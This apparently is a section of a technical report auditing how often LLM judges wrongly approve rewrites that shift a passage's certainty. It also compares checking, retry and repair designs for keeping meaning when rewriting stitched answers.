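Four models judged every passage under three conditions. In the *bare* condition, the altered words were the only change. In the *rewrite* condition, Gemma 4 31B had also reworded all the other sentences, and a program confirmed that it kept the altered sentence word for word. In the *checklist* condition, the judges saw the same rewrites with longer instructions to check every claim, qualification, negation, frequency, scope and cause, and to reject any change in certainty even if the gist was the same.

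Each judge saw the original with three candidates: the altered passage, a copy with only a heading added, and a text that contradicted the original. A good judge would accept only the copy with the heading. The table shows how often each judge wrongly approved the altered passage.

| Judge | Bare | Rewrite | Rewrite with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 (45%) | 61 of 77 (79%) | 19 of 80 (24%) |
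| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 (0%) | 18 of 78 (23%) | 0 of 77 (0%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 (16%) | 60 of 77 (78%) | 1 of 78 (1%) |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 (1%) | 27 of 78 (35%) | 0 of 78 (0%) |

Where a judge gave a verdict on both the bare edit and the rewrite of a passage, rewriting raised false approvals by 23 to 60 percentage points. No judge approved a bare edit and then rejected the rewrite of the same passage. So a judge that looks excellent on isolated edits, like GLM or Qwen, may still approve a quarter or a third of the same errors in a real rewrite.

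One likely reason is that an altered word stands out when it is the only difference. In a rewrite, a judge has to decide which of many differences matter, and one stronger adverb is a small part of them. The judge may also be comparing the overall message, which usually survives.

A judge can notice the change and approve it anyway. One passage said that we "often mistake familiarity for understanding", and the edit changed "often" to "always". DeepSeek rejected the bare edit but approved the rewrite, calling the difference a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". With the checklist, it rejected that same rewrite. It could evidently see the difference without the checklist, so the checklist changed the standard it applied. But only 26 of the 166 explanations for false approvals in the rewrite condition contained both the old and the new wording, so in most cases we can't tell whether the judge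 noticed the change.

Kaliutau's prompt told Gemma to retain "all factual propositions and qualifications", but when an assistant reviewed 24 of the rewrites without access to the verdicts, 20 showed a possible further shift in meaning. One presented an inference about the structure of the universe as certain. This is more evidence that a model may not follow an instruction to keep the content, though the prompt also told Gemma to reword every sentence and avoid the original phrasing.

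These further shifts make the audit harder to interpret. The judges approved the rewrites more often than the bare edits, even though many of the rewrites probably contained more errors, which makes the result more worrying. But a judge using the checklist may have rejected some rewrites because of the further shifts, without noticing the planted shift.

The audit has several other limits:

- **One rewriter and one annotator.** Other models might write rewrites that are easier to check. A single annotator also decided which edits changed the meaning, a judgment that *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* describes as inherently difficult for scientific claims.
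- **Planted errors.** Every altered passage contained an error by design, so the results don't show how often errors get past a judge in ordinary use.
- **Incomplete coverage.** The judges returned usable answers to 924 of 960 requests. Only three of the eight planned comparisons met the audit's own standards for completeness and reliability, although every effect keeps its direction whatever the missing answers would have been.
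- **No faithful paraphrases.** The only text the judges should have accepted was a copy with a heading added. A judge that rejected every thorough rewrite would have done perfectly on the checklist test.

The last limit matters most for a fluency rewrite, because a check that rejects every good rewrite is useless. GLM with the checklist rejected 8 of the 77 copies that differed only by a heading, which is a small warning sign. The other three judges accepted all of theirs.

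### Combining several checks

Anand, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOIR*, describe a system that makes a rewrite pass several checks. It manages the notes that an AI agent keeps about long conversations, and it sometimes merges similar notes into a shorter one. It accepts a merged note only if:

1. At least two of three differently worded prompts to a judge, Llama 3.1 8B, lead it to conclude that nothing is missing. One asks for strict entailment, one goes through the facts as a checklist, and one asks the judge to search hard for a lost fact.
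2. The note keeps at least 45% of the originals' content words.
3. It is no longer than 90% of the originals' combined length.

A different model, Mistral 7B, then audited 100 accepted merges and found no losses, compared with 18 in 100 merges made without the checks. The true loss rate with the checks could still be as high as 2.95%, at 95% confidence. Of 1,120 test questions that the notes could answer before merging, three became unanswerable with the checks and 24 without them.

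Anand and colleagues give no overall rejection rate. In a pilot on two sets of notes, the system accepted four merges when two of three votes were enough and none when all three were required. This suggests that one of the prompts led to an objection in each of the four. One note passed the vote, but a crude word-matching check rejected it because it kept only 28% of the content words and lost concrete ones such as "kids" and "research".

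The results are encouraging, but the three prompts check almost entirely for losses. Applied to the sentence about the town, they should catch the missing 4% and the missing dates, but they may miss "ended the ferry", which is an addition. Checking a fluency rewrite would also require a prompt for unsupported claims. Anand and colleagues wrote one for a separate feature that summarises a session. With it, the judge rejected a summary that another prompt had let through, in which a stray mention of a painting had become a separate fact. The audit also relied on a small model, which may overlook lost hedges as the judges in the other experiments did.

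### What to do when a rewrite fails

When a rewrite fails a check, the system can try again. In *Content vs. Form*, the model gets its failed version back with a reminder to preserve the meaning, but no explanation of what went wrong. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which has a model restructure mathematical papers, gives the model a list of the discrepancies and allows five attempts. If the fifth attempt also fails, the system uses it anyway as long as the format is valid. That may be tolerable when further checks follow, but with a stitched answer, the reader would get a text that had already failed the check.

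Retrying also gives faulty rewrites more chances to pass the check. Suppose half of all rewrites contain a fault, and the check catches 60% of the faulty ones and never rejects a good one. Of every 100 first attempts, 50 are good and pass, 20 are faulty and pass, and 30 are rejected. If the system replaces the rejected rewrites with the concatenated answer, 20% of readers get a faulty rewrite. If it retries until a version passes, with the same odds on each attempt, the share rises to about 29% (20 out of 70). Telling the model exactly what it got wrong should improve the odds on each retry.

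Repairing only the faulty sentence leaves the rest of the text unchanged. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares three ways of doing this on 916 answers. A checker had flagged 3,014 of the 7,926 claims in those answers.

| Repair | Claims left in the answers |
|---|---|
| Delete every flagged claim | 62.0% |
| Replace it with text from the source where possible, otherwise delete it | 71.6% |
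| Rewrite it, then try source text, then delete it | 79.3% |

The model proposed 1,686 rewritten claims, and only 913 passed a final check. Even with source text as a backup, the system deleted more than half of the flagged claims. A stitched answer should be easier to repair, because each sentence can be replaced with the fragments behind it. But the repaired text needs another check, since inserting a sentence can change what a nearby "it" refers to. In the town example, one sentence contains all three unsupported claims and covers all four fragments, so replacing it brings back the whole concatenated answer.

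Falling back to the concatenated answer guarantees that the rewrite has changed nothing, but the text is disjointed. The more often a check rejects faithful rewrites, the more often readers get disjointed text for no benefit. *SatIR* (2026), a system that matches patients to clinical trials, first retries with specific feedback and then falls back to a less processed version of the text. A system that stitches answers together could use a similar middle option and reorder the fragments without rewording them. This would keep every qualifier, such as "may" or "about", but the result would still need a check for pronouns and linking words that no longer fit.
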